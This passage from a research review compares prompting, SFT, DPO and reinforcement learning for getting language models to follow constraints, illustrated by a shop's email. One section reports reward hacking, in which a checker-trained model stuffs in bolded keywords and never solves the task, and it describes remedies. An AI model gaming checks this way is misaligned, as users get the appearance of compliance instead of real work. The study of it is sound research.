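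*Step-by-Step Mastery* (2025) makes a similar comparison on constraint data, with an emphasis on soft constraints. It reports that the same Mistral model averaged 52.9% across IFEval's four accuracies before training, 52.1% after SFT and 55.2% after DPO. On FollowBench, the model scored 44.9%, 45.1% and 46.9%, respectively. The DPO version was also trained on data ordered by difficulty, so part of its lead may come from the ordering.

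### Three examples against full instruction tuning

Comparisons between in-context examples and fine-tuning mostly concern the broader question of whether a base model can become a useful assistant without changing its weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, argue that three good examples can achieve much of this. Their method, URIAL, puts the same short set of rules and three questions with polished answers before every request. The answers open in a friendly way, list their points and close with a summary. The prefix is about 1,000 tokens long.

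The URIAL paper compared base models using its method against the official tuned versions on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and safety.

| Base model | No examples | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

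URIAL beat the tuned versions of the two stronger models. The style of the examples mattered a great deal, since Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18 with ordinary ones. Increasing the number of examples from three to eight hardly changed the averages, though for Llama 2 7B it improved safety and lowered every other score.

To explain the result, Lin and colleagues compared the tuned Llama 2 7B with its base version token by token. The tuned model's token was also the base model's most probable token in 77.7% of positions, and was among its three most probable in 92.2%. The tokens that changed were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello" and "However". They conclude that tuning mainly teaches style, which in-context examples can also convey.

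That argument is less convincing for constraints, because a single stray comma makes the shop's email fail. High average agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence of whether their responses meet every constraint.

The comparison also holds only the base model fixed. URIAL uses three examples, while developers trained the official versions on far more data and for a wider range of purposes. The scoring rewards engaging, well-organised answers, and the three examples demonstrate those same qualities.

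### Equal numbers of examples

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) tested URIAL on more models and then compared methods using the same number of examples. They used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10 for general quality but does not check constraints one by one.

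On this test, the official tuned version had a higher average than URIAL for all nine models. URIAL scored higher on the first question for only two, Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. For Llama 3.1 8B, URIAL scored 6.95 on the first question and the tuned version scored 8.27.

The examples accounted for only part of URIAL's score. Lin and colleagues used settings that make the model choose the most probable token each time and discourage repetition. With these settings, a later base version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

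For the matched comparison, Zhao and colleagues used SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers. They either put randomly selected examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the base model on the same number of examples, and repeated each test with several random selections.

On first questions, putting examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on them worked almost equally well for Mistral-7B up to 50 examples, about as many as its prompt could hold. For Llama 3.1 8B, examples in the prompt did better than fine-tuning with 3 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best result from the prompt, which used 20 to 30.

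Scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples in the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B's score fell slightly with more than 100, whereas fine-tuning kept improving scores as the data grew. Adding examples to the prompt also soon stopped helping on a second test, AlpacaEval 2.0. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 3.0% with no examples to 15.1% with ten, but was only 15.5% with 50.

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar limit outside chat. Scores from examples in the prompt alone often stopped rising after 10 to 20 examples. In one puzzle about odd and even counts, 100 examples in the prompt gave about 20% accuracy. Fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples, and fine-tuning a model that also had examples in its prompt needed only about 30. Developers can combine the two methods, although this result comes from a task with a single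 right answer.

### Follow-up questions and tuned models

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning and in-context examples differed most on follow-up questions. Fine-tuning improved the answers to these questions even though SkillMix contains no follow-ups. In-context examples made the answers worse, and with enough examples the score fell below that of the base model. The model seems to have copied the examples' pattern of one question and one answer.

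Examples that included a follow-up repaired part of the damage. The table gives scores on the second question.

| Prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.68 | 5.17 |
| URIAL, single questions | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| URIAL, with follow-ups | 5.68 | 6.44 |
| URIAL plus three labelled SkillMix examples with follow-ups | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| Official tuned version, no examples | 7.21 | 7.73 |

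Using six SkillMix examples with follow-ups instead of three brought no further benefit.

The two methods also differ in how long they affect the model's predictions. Zhao and colleagues measured how far each one moved the next-token probabilities from those of the base model. URIAL's effect was strong for the first few tokens and then fell almost to zero, while the effect of fine-tuning on as few as three examples lasted. This could matter for a constraint that applies late in a response, such as the shop's closing sentence. However, they used general examples, and an example that ends with the required kind of sentence might have a different effect.

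Most developers start from a model that already follows instructions, and the general examples lowered the scores of such a model. The tuned Mistral-7B scored 7.92 on first questions without examples and 7.58 with URIAL, and its score on follow-ups fell from 7.18 to 6.48. But Ye and colleagues found that examples with the same types of constraint as the request were associated with higher compliance in most tuned models. A polished answer about another subject is therefore unlikely to help the shop, but the hotel message still might.

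### The controlled comparisons side by side

No published study appears to have tested in-context examples, SFT and DPO on the same constraints with the same data. ContextIF uses the same base model as the trained systems it is compared with, but not the same training data. The IOPO experiments compare SFT with DPO on the same instructions but don't test in-context examples. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) doesn't test them either, but it compares DPO with GRPO using the same prompts and starting models, and GRPO did better.

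The table lists the comparisons in which at least the base model is the same. Differences are in percentage points unless the table gives another scale. Where He and colleagues tested several models, the results appear in the same order as in the tables above.

| Study and comparison | Also held fixed | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: several constraints against mostly one | Number of examples, teacher | FollowBench: +2.8 and +3.5. IFEval: +1.7 and −0.3 | Small training sets; possible overlap with the test |
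| He and colleagues: corrected against teacher-written responses, both with SFT | Instructions, loss | IFEval: +4.8, +5.0 and +1.7 | Only the corrections had help from a checker |
| He and colleagues: DPO plus SFT against SFT on corrected responses | Instructions, source of responses | IFEval: +4.1, +2.0 and +0.2. CELLO: 11.9 lower on its own scale | Combined loss; different learning rate |
| Raghavendra and colleagues: SFT alone against SFT followed by DPO | Number of examples, source dataset | SFT better below 1,000 examples, the combination better with larger budgets | Base models under 10 billion parameters; a pair counts as one example |
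| Yao and colleagues: DPO against SFT | Source dataset, number of items, training settings | IFEval: +2.6 over four seeds | General preference data |
| *Step-by-Step Mastery*: DPO against SFT | Method of generating data | IFEval average: +3.1. FollowBench: +1.8 | DPO data also in order of difficulty |
| Zhang and colleagues (IOPO): DPO against SFT | Training instructions | TRACE: +6.0. Other tests: +3.1 | TRACE also supplied the training data |
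| Lin and colleagues: three examples against official tuning | Nothing else | From 0.14 lower to 0.19 higher on a 5-point scale | Very different amounts of data; general quality only |
| Zhao and colleagues: examples in the prompt against SFT | Number and source of examples | Similar or better on first questions with up to about 30 examples; worse on follow-ups | General quality only; base models |

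## Constraints unseen in training, and the comparison with reinforcement learning

Suppose the shop trains a model until its emails reliably leave out commas, then adds a new rule that no two neighbouring words may begin with the same letter. The model should follow the new rule better than it did before the training if it has learned to work out what a constraint demands, but not if it has only learned to drop commas.

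Many of the experiments above can't distinguish these cases because they tested the same types of constraint as the training data contained. Exceptions include He and colleagues' test on unfamiliar Chinese instructions and ContextIF's test on constraint types withheld from training.

### A test with new constraints

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, by Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues, introduces IFBench, a benchmark that measures compliance with unfamiliar constraints. IFBench has 58 types of hard constraint that do not appear in IFEval. Some came from people who use language models, and the researchers wrote others to cover skills such as counting, copying part of the prompt and manipulating words. One constraint requires a response to contain two statements for every question.

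Each of the 300 prompts adds constraints to a real user's request. The requests come from a previously unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and annotators checked that each request and its constraints made sense together. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that 256 of the prompts have one constraint and 44 have two. A low score therefore mostly reflects trouble with individual constraints, not with combining them.

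In 2025, leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, and most scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's 25 constraint types. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the team chose challenging constraints for IFBench. Keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions is harder than leaving out commas, even for a model trained on neither.

Scores have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis lists Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%, just behind Grok 4.3. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind IFBench, reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and between 54.3% and 58.6% for three Claude models. One of these, Claude Opus 4.7, tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Artificial Analysis' index of overall capability, so a strong general model can still be weak on these constraints.

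IFBench's constraints are now public, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* uses IFBench instructions for training. A high score may therefore come from training on the same constraint types that the benchmark tests.

### Reinforcement learning from checkers

Pyatkin and colleagues mainly train with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that ContextIF uses to train its generator, but they apply it directly to the model that answers the request. The model writes several responses to a request, checkers give each one a reward, and GRPO reinforces those that score above the group's average.

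Suppose four versions of the shop's email meet five, four, four and three of the five constraints. If the reward is the share of constraints met, the rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. An all-or-nothing reward would give the first email 1 and the others 0. The all-or-nothing reward matches instruction-level accuracy, but the model learns nothing from a request if every email written for it fails. Rewarding the share of constraints met still gives higher rewards to the emails that miss fewer constraints.

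The method works only if the model sometimes produces a good response for training to reinforce. Before training, Peng and colleagues checked whether two models did so by giving each 64 attempts at every IFEval prompt. The share of prompts with at least one fully compliant response was more than 20% higher than with a single attempt.

Offline DPO learns from fixed pairs, which may not cover the mistakes the model makes later in training. In reinforcement learning, as in online DPO, the current model writes the responses, so the responses being checked contain the mistakes it is making now. Reinforcement learning also doesn't require a correct email, only the request and a way to check the answer.

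### Which training constraints help

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraint types, called IFTrain, so that they could train models without using IFBench's constraints, and combined them with the 25 from IFEval. They applied GRPO, with 16 responses per request, to Tülu 3 8B, an open model from Ai2 that had already been through SFT and DPO. The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%.

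The model therefore learned something that carried over to new constraints. Accuracy rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on IFBench's word constraints, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on its counting constraints. The same team wrote the training and test constraints, and both sets require skills such as copying and counting, so transfer to constraints that need quite different skills could be weaker.

The researchers also varied the training data to see what helped:

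- **Constraints per request:** Training with up to five or six constraints worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two.
- **Types of constraint:** Adding more of IFEval's types to IFTrain improved IFEval scores but made less difference on IFBench.
- **Range of values:** Training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20 gave worse results than using the same range for both. A wider range that included the test values did as well as the matching range, and often better.
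- **Missing categories:** Leaving out length or keyword constraints hurt IFEval scores the most. Leaving out letter case or format made almost no difference.

For the shop, this suggests training with many different word limits and several constraints per email, even if most of its real requests say "fewer than 60 words".

A comparison of two other methods also suggests that variety helps. VerIF, Peng and colleagues' method, trains on five broad types of constraint: length, keywords, format, content and style. It raised the strict instruction-level score of Tülu 3's SFT version on IFEval from 68.4% to 84.5%. Scores rose in most of the test's categories, including some missing from the training data, which Peng and colleagues take as evidence of generalisation.

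On IFBench, however, the VerIF model scored only 23.5% when Hong, Cheng and colleagues tested it for *STAIF*, compared with 22.1% for the model it started from. Their own method, which trains on 26 subcategories of constraint, raised the same starting model's score to 50.3%. The two methods also differ in other ways, but VerIF's result shows that a large gain on IFEval can come with almost no gain on less familiar constraints.

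Pyatkin and colleagues also tried training on conversations in which the user asks the model to rewrite an existing answer to meet a constraint. Mixing these with ordinary requests raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on single-turn IFBench prompts from 45.9% to 54.8%, but lowered its IFEval score from 89.1% to 86.6%.

### GRPO and DPO on the same prompts

The same paper contains the most direct comparison of the two methods. Pyatkin and colleagues trained two versions of Tülu 3 8B with DPO and with GRPO, using the same prompts, constraints and checking programs. The table gives strict accuracy.

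| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| After SFT | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| After SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| After SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored higher in all four comparisons. It led by 9 to 10 points on IFEval, or about 50 of the 541 prompts, but by only 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench, or about ten and four of the 300 prompts. In this experiment, GRPO was much better on constraint types seen in training but only slightly better on new ones.

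The DPO-trained model's apparent drop on IFEval after a further round of DPO may not be real. The paper puts the starting models at 72.8% (SFT) and 81.1% (DPO), but these are probably loose scores, since Peng and colleagues measured the SFT model at 68.4% under strict scoring and 71.7% under loose scoring.

In this experiment, DPO and GRPO used responses from different sources. For DPO, five other models answered the prompts, and each pair contrasted a response that met every constraint with one that did not. The GRPO model learned from its own responses. DPO's disadvantage could therefore come partly from pairs that did not contain the mistakes Tülu was making.

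Good pairs were also hard to find. The five models met every constraint in only 6% to 26% of cases, and they tended to succeed on the same easy prompts. Of the instances they got fully right, 54% had one constraint and only 2% had five. Both methods then trained on the 31,751 prompts that had produced a usable pair. Using the same prompts makes the comparison fair, but it removes GRPO's advantage of being able to train on hard prompts that no other model has solved. This may partly explain why GRPO reached only 30.6% on IFBench here, compared with 44.6% with the full recipe.

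### When a model does the checking

A program can't check soft constraints such as a warm tone, so the reward has to come from another source. *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge whether a response meets each constraint in a checklist. The reward is the share of constraints judged to be met.

They used this critic for both DPO and GRPO on 18,500 complex instructions. For DPO, the model being trained wrote ten responses to each instruction, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. For GRPO, it wrote 32 responses to each. The CFBench and SysBench columns give instruction-level accuracy.

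| Model | Training | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench | SysBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 51.4 | 46 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 57.7 | 52 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 58.8 | 59 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 56.8 | 32 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 64.1 | 41 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 65.1 | 50 | 66.4 |

Here the DPO pairs came from the model's own responses, and GRPO led by only about one point on Multi-IF, which uses hard constraints like IFEval's. This fits the idea that DPO fell behind in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment because other models wrote its pairs. On SysBench, though, GRPO led by 17 to 22 points, so using the model's own responses does not close the gap on every benchmark.

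GRPO also depended more on a good judge. When Wen, Niu and colleagues replaced the critic with a general reward model, GRPO did worse than DPO at every turn of Multi-IF for both models. Qwen2.5-7B even fell slightly below its original score at the first turn. GRPO has the judge score new responses throughout training, which gives the model more opportunities to learn the judge's mistakes.

VerIF uses code to check hard constraints (length, keywords and format) and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to check soft constraints (everything else). The reward is the average of two all-or-nothing scores, one for each type. Peng and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 with different parts of the checker removed.

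| Checks used in training | IFEval, strict | Multi-IF, third turn |
|---|---|---|
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 |
| QwQ for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 |
| QwQ for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 |

Checking only the hard constraints gave the worst results, even though both tests consist of hard constraints. About 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, so this version did not check most of them. The quality of the judge also mattered. Replacing QwQ with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that does not reason first, gave an IFEval score of 76.9%.

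Model judges also require a lot of compute. QwQ ran on eight GPUs and took about 180 seconds to grade each batch of responses, roughly 80% of the time for a training step. A seven-billion-parameter judge trained to imitate QwQ took 120 seconds per batch on one GPU, and the model trained with it still scored 80.0% on IFEval.

Reinforcement learning does not always add much. Liu and colleagues applied GRPO to models already trained with SFT on the RECAST data, using the share of constraints met as the reward. Llama 3.1 8B gained about one point on IFEval and 4.7 on FollowBench, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.6 and 3.6. Each model's average on RECAST's own test rose by little more than a point.

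### DPO for soft constraints, GRPO for hard ones

STAIF uses both methods in turn. Its first stage trains on soft constraints with a form of DPO that compares one preferred response with three rejected ones. To get the rejected responses, Hong and colleagues have a stronger model answer altered versions of the request. One version lacks half the soft constraints, another lacks all of them, and a third reverses them, for instance by asking for a cold tone instead of a warm one.

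With h⁺ as the log-ratio of the preferred response and hᵢ⁻ as those of the rejected responses, the loss is:

L = −log [exp(β h⁺) / (exp(β h⁺) + Σᵢ exp(β hᵢ⁻))]

With one rejected response, this is the ordinary DPO loss. Using three rejected responses instead of one raised Qwen2.5-7B's score after this stage from 76.3% to 79.4% on IFEval and from 34.0% to 38.4% on IFBench.

The next stage is GRPO, which uses the share of hard constraints met as the reward. The table compares the full method with its separate stages and with ordinary SFT and DPO on the same dataset of about 31,000 instructions. All figures are strict instruction-level accuracy.

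| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B: IFBench | Tülu 3 SFT: IFEval | Tülu 3 SFT: IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 69.4 | 24.4 | 68.3 | 22.1 |
| SFT | 75.8 | 29.2 | 77.4 | 28.6 |
| DPO | 78.1 | 35.2 | 78.2 | 32.9 |
| Soft-constraint stage only | 79.4 | 38.4 | 80.1 | 35.0 |
| GRPO stage only | 80.2 | 37.8 | 85.1 | 42.2 |
| Both stages | 87.0 | 44.2 | 90.4 | 50.3 |

DPO beat SFT by more on IFBench than on IFEval, which is the opposite of what He and colleagues' result on unfamiliar instructions would suggest. Although IFEval has no soft constraints, the soft-constraint stage also raised IFEval scores by 10 to 12 points, probably because the preferred responses met all the constraints, including the hard ones.

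Using two stages gives the model more training, so Hong and colleagues also tried DPO followed by reinforcement learning with every constraint in both stages. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 84.5% on IFEval and 41.1% on IFBench. Separating soft and hard constraints therefore added about three points on each test, while most of the gain came from using both methods. The results come from single runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

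On CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints, STAIF helped less. Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-level accuracy rose from 44% to 51%, and Tülu's rose from 29% to 35%, only two points more than with SFT.

### Fresh samples, computation or the loss

GRPO's lead over DPO could come from its loss, the computation it uses to generate responses, or the fact that those responses are fresh.

The losses are less different than they look. Suppose the current model writes two emails and only the first passes the checks. GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. Leaving aside its limits on the size of the update and any adjustment for length, it changes the weights in this direction:

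∇ log p(y⁺ | x; θ) − ∇ log p(y⁻ | x; θ)

∇ is the gradient, the direction that raises a log-probability fastest. DPO moves in the same direction as GRPO, multiplied by βσ(−margin). The main difference is that DPO's update shrinks as the margin grows, while GRPO's keeps the same weight whenever the model produces one pass and one failure.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested the effect of fresh responses by varying how often the model that generates them is updated. In offline DPO, the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generates all the responses. In online DPO, the newest version generates them at every step, and in semi-online DPO the generating model is updated every few steps. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge.

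| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 54.3 |

Online DPO did about as well as GRPO, and both were clearly better than offline DPO. On these tasks, most of the gap comes from using responses sampled from the current model during training, rather than from the choice of loss.

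The number of responses per prompt mattered less. Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit in mathematics from giving GRPO more than eight responses, or from giving DPO every pairing of right and wrong answers instead of one random pair. They also got 58.9% on Math500 when they updated the model that generated the responses only every 100 steps, which makes it easier to generate many responses in parallel. Still, *Humanline* (2025) summarizes earlier work as showing that online training can reach higher scores but needs more time and computation and is less stable.

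There is less evidence on constraints. In AutoIF, online pairs beat offline ones by less than two points on IFEval, a much smaller margin than GRPO's lead in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) compares several losses on the training data that Pyatkin and colleagues released. A DPO-style loss averaged 61.0%, just behind the paper's own method at 61.3% and ahead of two versions of GRPO. So the DPO-style loss can be competitive with the other losses on checkable constraints.

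Together, these results suggest that stale or borrowed responses are the most likely cause of DPO's disadvantage. A firmer test would compare offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO on the same constraints, with the same number of generated responses. Until then, a developer who already has checkers and a DPO set-up has good reason to try fresh preference pairs before switching to GRPO.

### Responses that exploit the checker

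A model trained against a checker can learn to pass the checks without doing the task. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, using at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. The trained model's response repeats the keywords in bold over and over but never solves the problem.

To measure the effect, they removed the constraints from the test prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each response answered the rest. On both IFEval and IFBench, the model's responses got lower ratings after reinforcement learning than before, even though they met more constraints.

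They then added a general reward model to the checks. A response that earned any reward from the checkers gained an extra 1 if the reward model scored it above 7, and lost 0.5 otherwise. For example, an email that earned 1 from the checkers would end up with 2 if it was also a good answer and 0.5 if it was not.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
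| Checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checkers and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model restored most of the lost quality on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the drop in instruction following as slight, but the model lost about three quarters of its gain on IFBench. The combined run may have been shorter, at 1,100 steps, which could explain some of the loss.

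Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same pattern in publicly released models, which met more constraints after this kind of training but gave worse answers. Their remedy, CALIF, adds a bonus based on how probable the response is under the original model when the prompt contains the request without its constraints. A page of repeated keywords is a very improbable answer to a question about flower prices, so it should get only a small bonus. The method needs no extra judge, and the trained models beat their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons on tests that score responses against detailed criteria.

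*IFDECORATOR* (2025) takes a stricter approach. A model works out what the user wants and decides whether the response delivers it. The response gets a reward only if it passes this check and all the others. For the shop, an email that never mentions the parcel would get no reward, even if it followed the rules on commas and length.

Model judges can be exploited too. Peng and colleagues found that rewards rose faster when QwQ was the only checker than when code was, and suggest that a model may be easier to fool. But they found no general loss of quality when the two checks were combined. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Tülu 3's SFT version rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, though a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 16.6% to 15.5%. STAIF also preserved general quality, and MT-Bench scores rose from 7.4 to 7.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 6.3 to 7.1 for Tülu. Both methods train on soft constraints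 as well as hard ones, which may make it harder for a model to succeed with text that has no substance.

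## Compliance in models that reason before answering

Most of the experiments above used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters that answer immediately. Many newer models write out their reasoning, sometimes thousands of words, before they answer. Special markers separate the reasoning from the answer, and applications usually show only the answer. If such a model uses commas while planning the shop's email, it doesn't matter to the shop as long as the email itself has none.

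Reasoning before answering lets a model count words or correct a draft, but it also puts a lot of text between an instruction, such as a ban on commas in an email, and the answer. Whether reasoning improves compliance depends on the constraint and on how the model learned to reason.

### Training on mathematics

Reasoning models learn largely from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, MathIF, to test how this affects compliance. MathIF adds 15 kinds of hard constraints to maths problems that range from primary school to international competition level. The constraints cover length, wording, format and how a response begins or ends. The 420 prompts are split equally among those with one, two and three constraints.

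The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in 50.7% of prompts. Model size predicted compliance poorly. Qwen3-4B (44.0%) did better than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (41.4%). Adding constraints also made 21 of the 23 models worse at solving the maths problems. Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% without constraints and 64.3% with them.

To isolate the effect of training, Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models using a set of about 40,000 maths problems. For SFT, they used 18,000 long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B that ended in a correct answer. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The table gives instruction-level accuracy on MathIF.

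| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 |

Compliance fell in all 12 cases, but most of the drops were small because the models rarely complied to begin with. A fall from 10.0% to 7.9%, for example, is a difference of nine prompts. The drop was clear for Qwen2.5-7B, which went from 67 compliant responses to 33 after SFT and 44 after reinforcement learning alone. Its average score on the maths tests rose from 13.6% to 23.1% after SFT and 28.4% after reinforcement learning. Neither kind of training rewarded the model for meeting constraints, so these results don't contradict the gains from SFT and GRPO on constraint data.

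Fu and colleagues also found lower compliance when the reasoning was longer. This could partly be because hard problems usually need longer reasoning and models complied less on them. Their experiments that varied length directly are better evidence. They added the word "Wait" each time a small model tried to stop reasoning, and the share of constraints it met fell steadily as they did this more often. They also continued reinforcement learning on the same model with different caps on response length. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, it met every constraint in 19.0% of prompts and averaged 28.7% on maths tests, compared with 14.3% and 39.8% with a cap of 8,000.

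Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning had a larger effect, raising Qwen3-32B's instruction-level accuracy from 43.8% to 59.3% but lowering its share of correct answers from 70.0% to 63.8%. Repetition also worked well in the long conversations that Robinette and colleagues studied, where the constraint was also far from the answer. In the version published at the ACL conference, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) still conclude that simple fixes recover only part of the lost compliance and somewhat weaken reasoning.

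### The same model with reasoning on and off

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one mixes the effect of reasoning with that of different training. Qwen3 models avoid this because users can turn their reasoning, or "thinking", on and off. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five of them on IFEval in both modes, with the same weights and prompts, and scored only the final answers. The table gives strict instruction-level accuracy and the share of prompts that passed in only one mode.

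| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Passed only with thinking | Passed only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

Thinking lowered the totals by only 0.55 to 3.52 points, but 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. For Qwen3-14B, 26 prompts switched to a pass and 29 to a fail, a net loss of three. Some prompts would probably switch after any small change to the input, so the pattern across types of constraint is more informative than the number of switches.

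Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 instruction types by how thinking affected compliance. Five "planning" types, such as word counts and letter counts, improved by an average of 5.3 points. Nine "precision" types, in which one stray token means failure, got worse by 8.5 points. Thinking had no consistent effect on the rest. The shop's request contains both kinds, so thinking might help with the 60-word limit but hurt compliance with the ban on commas and the fixed last sentence.

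This split partly reflects how the groups were chosen, because they came from the same Qwen3 results. Four Hunyuan models from Tencent provided a separate test. With thinking on, all four improved by 11 to 20 points on planning constraints and got worse by 5 to 10 points on precision constraints. Unlike Qwen3's total scores, theirs stayed level or rose by up to 3.3 points.

Much of the precision penalty comes from longer final answers, which have more places for a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the penalty shrank to about two points. This comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it may understate the penalty.

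Models that reasoned about a constraint did not always meet it. For planning constraints, the correlation between success and how closely the reasoning matched the constraint was only about 0.02. Another experiment copied internal activations from the mode that passed into the mode that failed, after the model had read the prompt but before it had written anything. For 52% of the precision failures and 31% of the planning failures, at least one such change led the model to meet the constraint. This suggests that many precision failures start before the model writes any reasoning, while the benefit for planning constraints depends more on the reasoning text itself.

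### Teaching a model to break down constraints

Chain-of-thought prompts often reduce compliance. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to shallow reasoning. An ordinary model asked to think step by step about a complex instruction tends to paraphrase it and then answer, without working out how the constraints fit together.

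Their method, RAIF, uses GRPO to reward reasoning that leads to compliant answers. A response gets 2 points if it meets every constraint, −2 if it meets none, and otherwise the fraction it meets. It gains another point if it separates its reasoning from its answer correctly and loses one if it doesn't. A correctly formatted email that met four of the shop's five constraints would therefore score 1.8, and one that met all five would score 3.

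RAIF also has two safeguards against shallow reasoning. It skips a request if the model's best reasoned answer scores below its worst answer written without reasoning. It adds an SFT loss on expert responses, which keeps the model's writing coherent. The table gives average scores on seven instruction-following benchmarks. The SFT column shows a separate baseline trained to imitate a strong reasoning model.

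| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | SFT | RAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.6 | 38.8 | 59.7 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 | 68.3 | 72.4 | 73.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 68.6 | 57.5 | 59.9 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0 | 54.5 | 64.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B | 39.0 | not reported | 40.2 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 65.7 | not reported | 64.9 | 66.4 |

The two small models gained more than ten points over direct answers, but the larger ones gained less than one point. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in training and produced endless reasoning. The averages also hide a trade-off. On IFEval, SFT raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 45.3% to 65.6%, while RAIF left it almost unchanged at 44.9%.

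Reasoning before answering helped most where constraints depend on one another. On ComplexBench, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score over direct answers by 5.2 points on *chain* instructions and 3.5 on *selection* instructions, but only 0.7 on *and* instructions.

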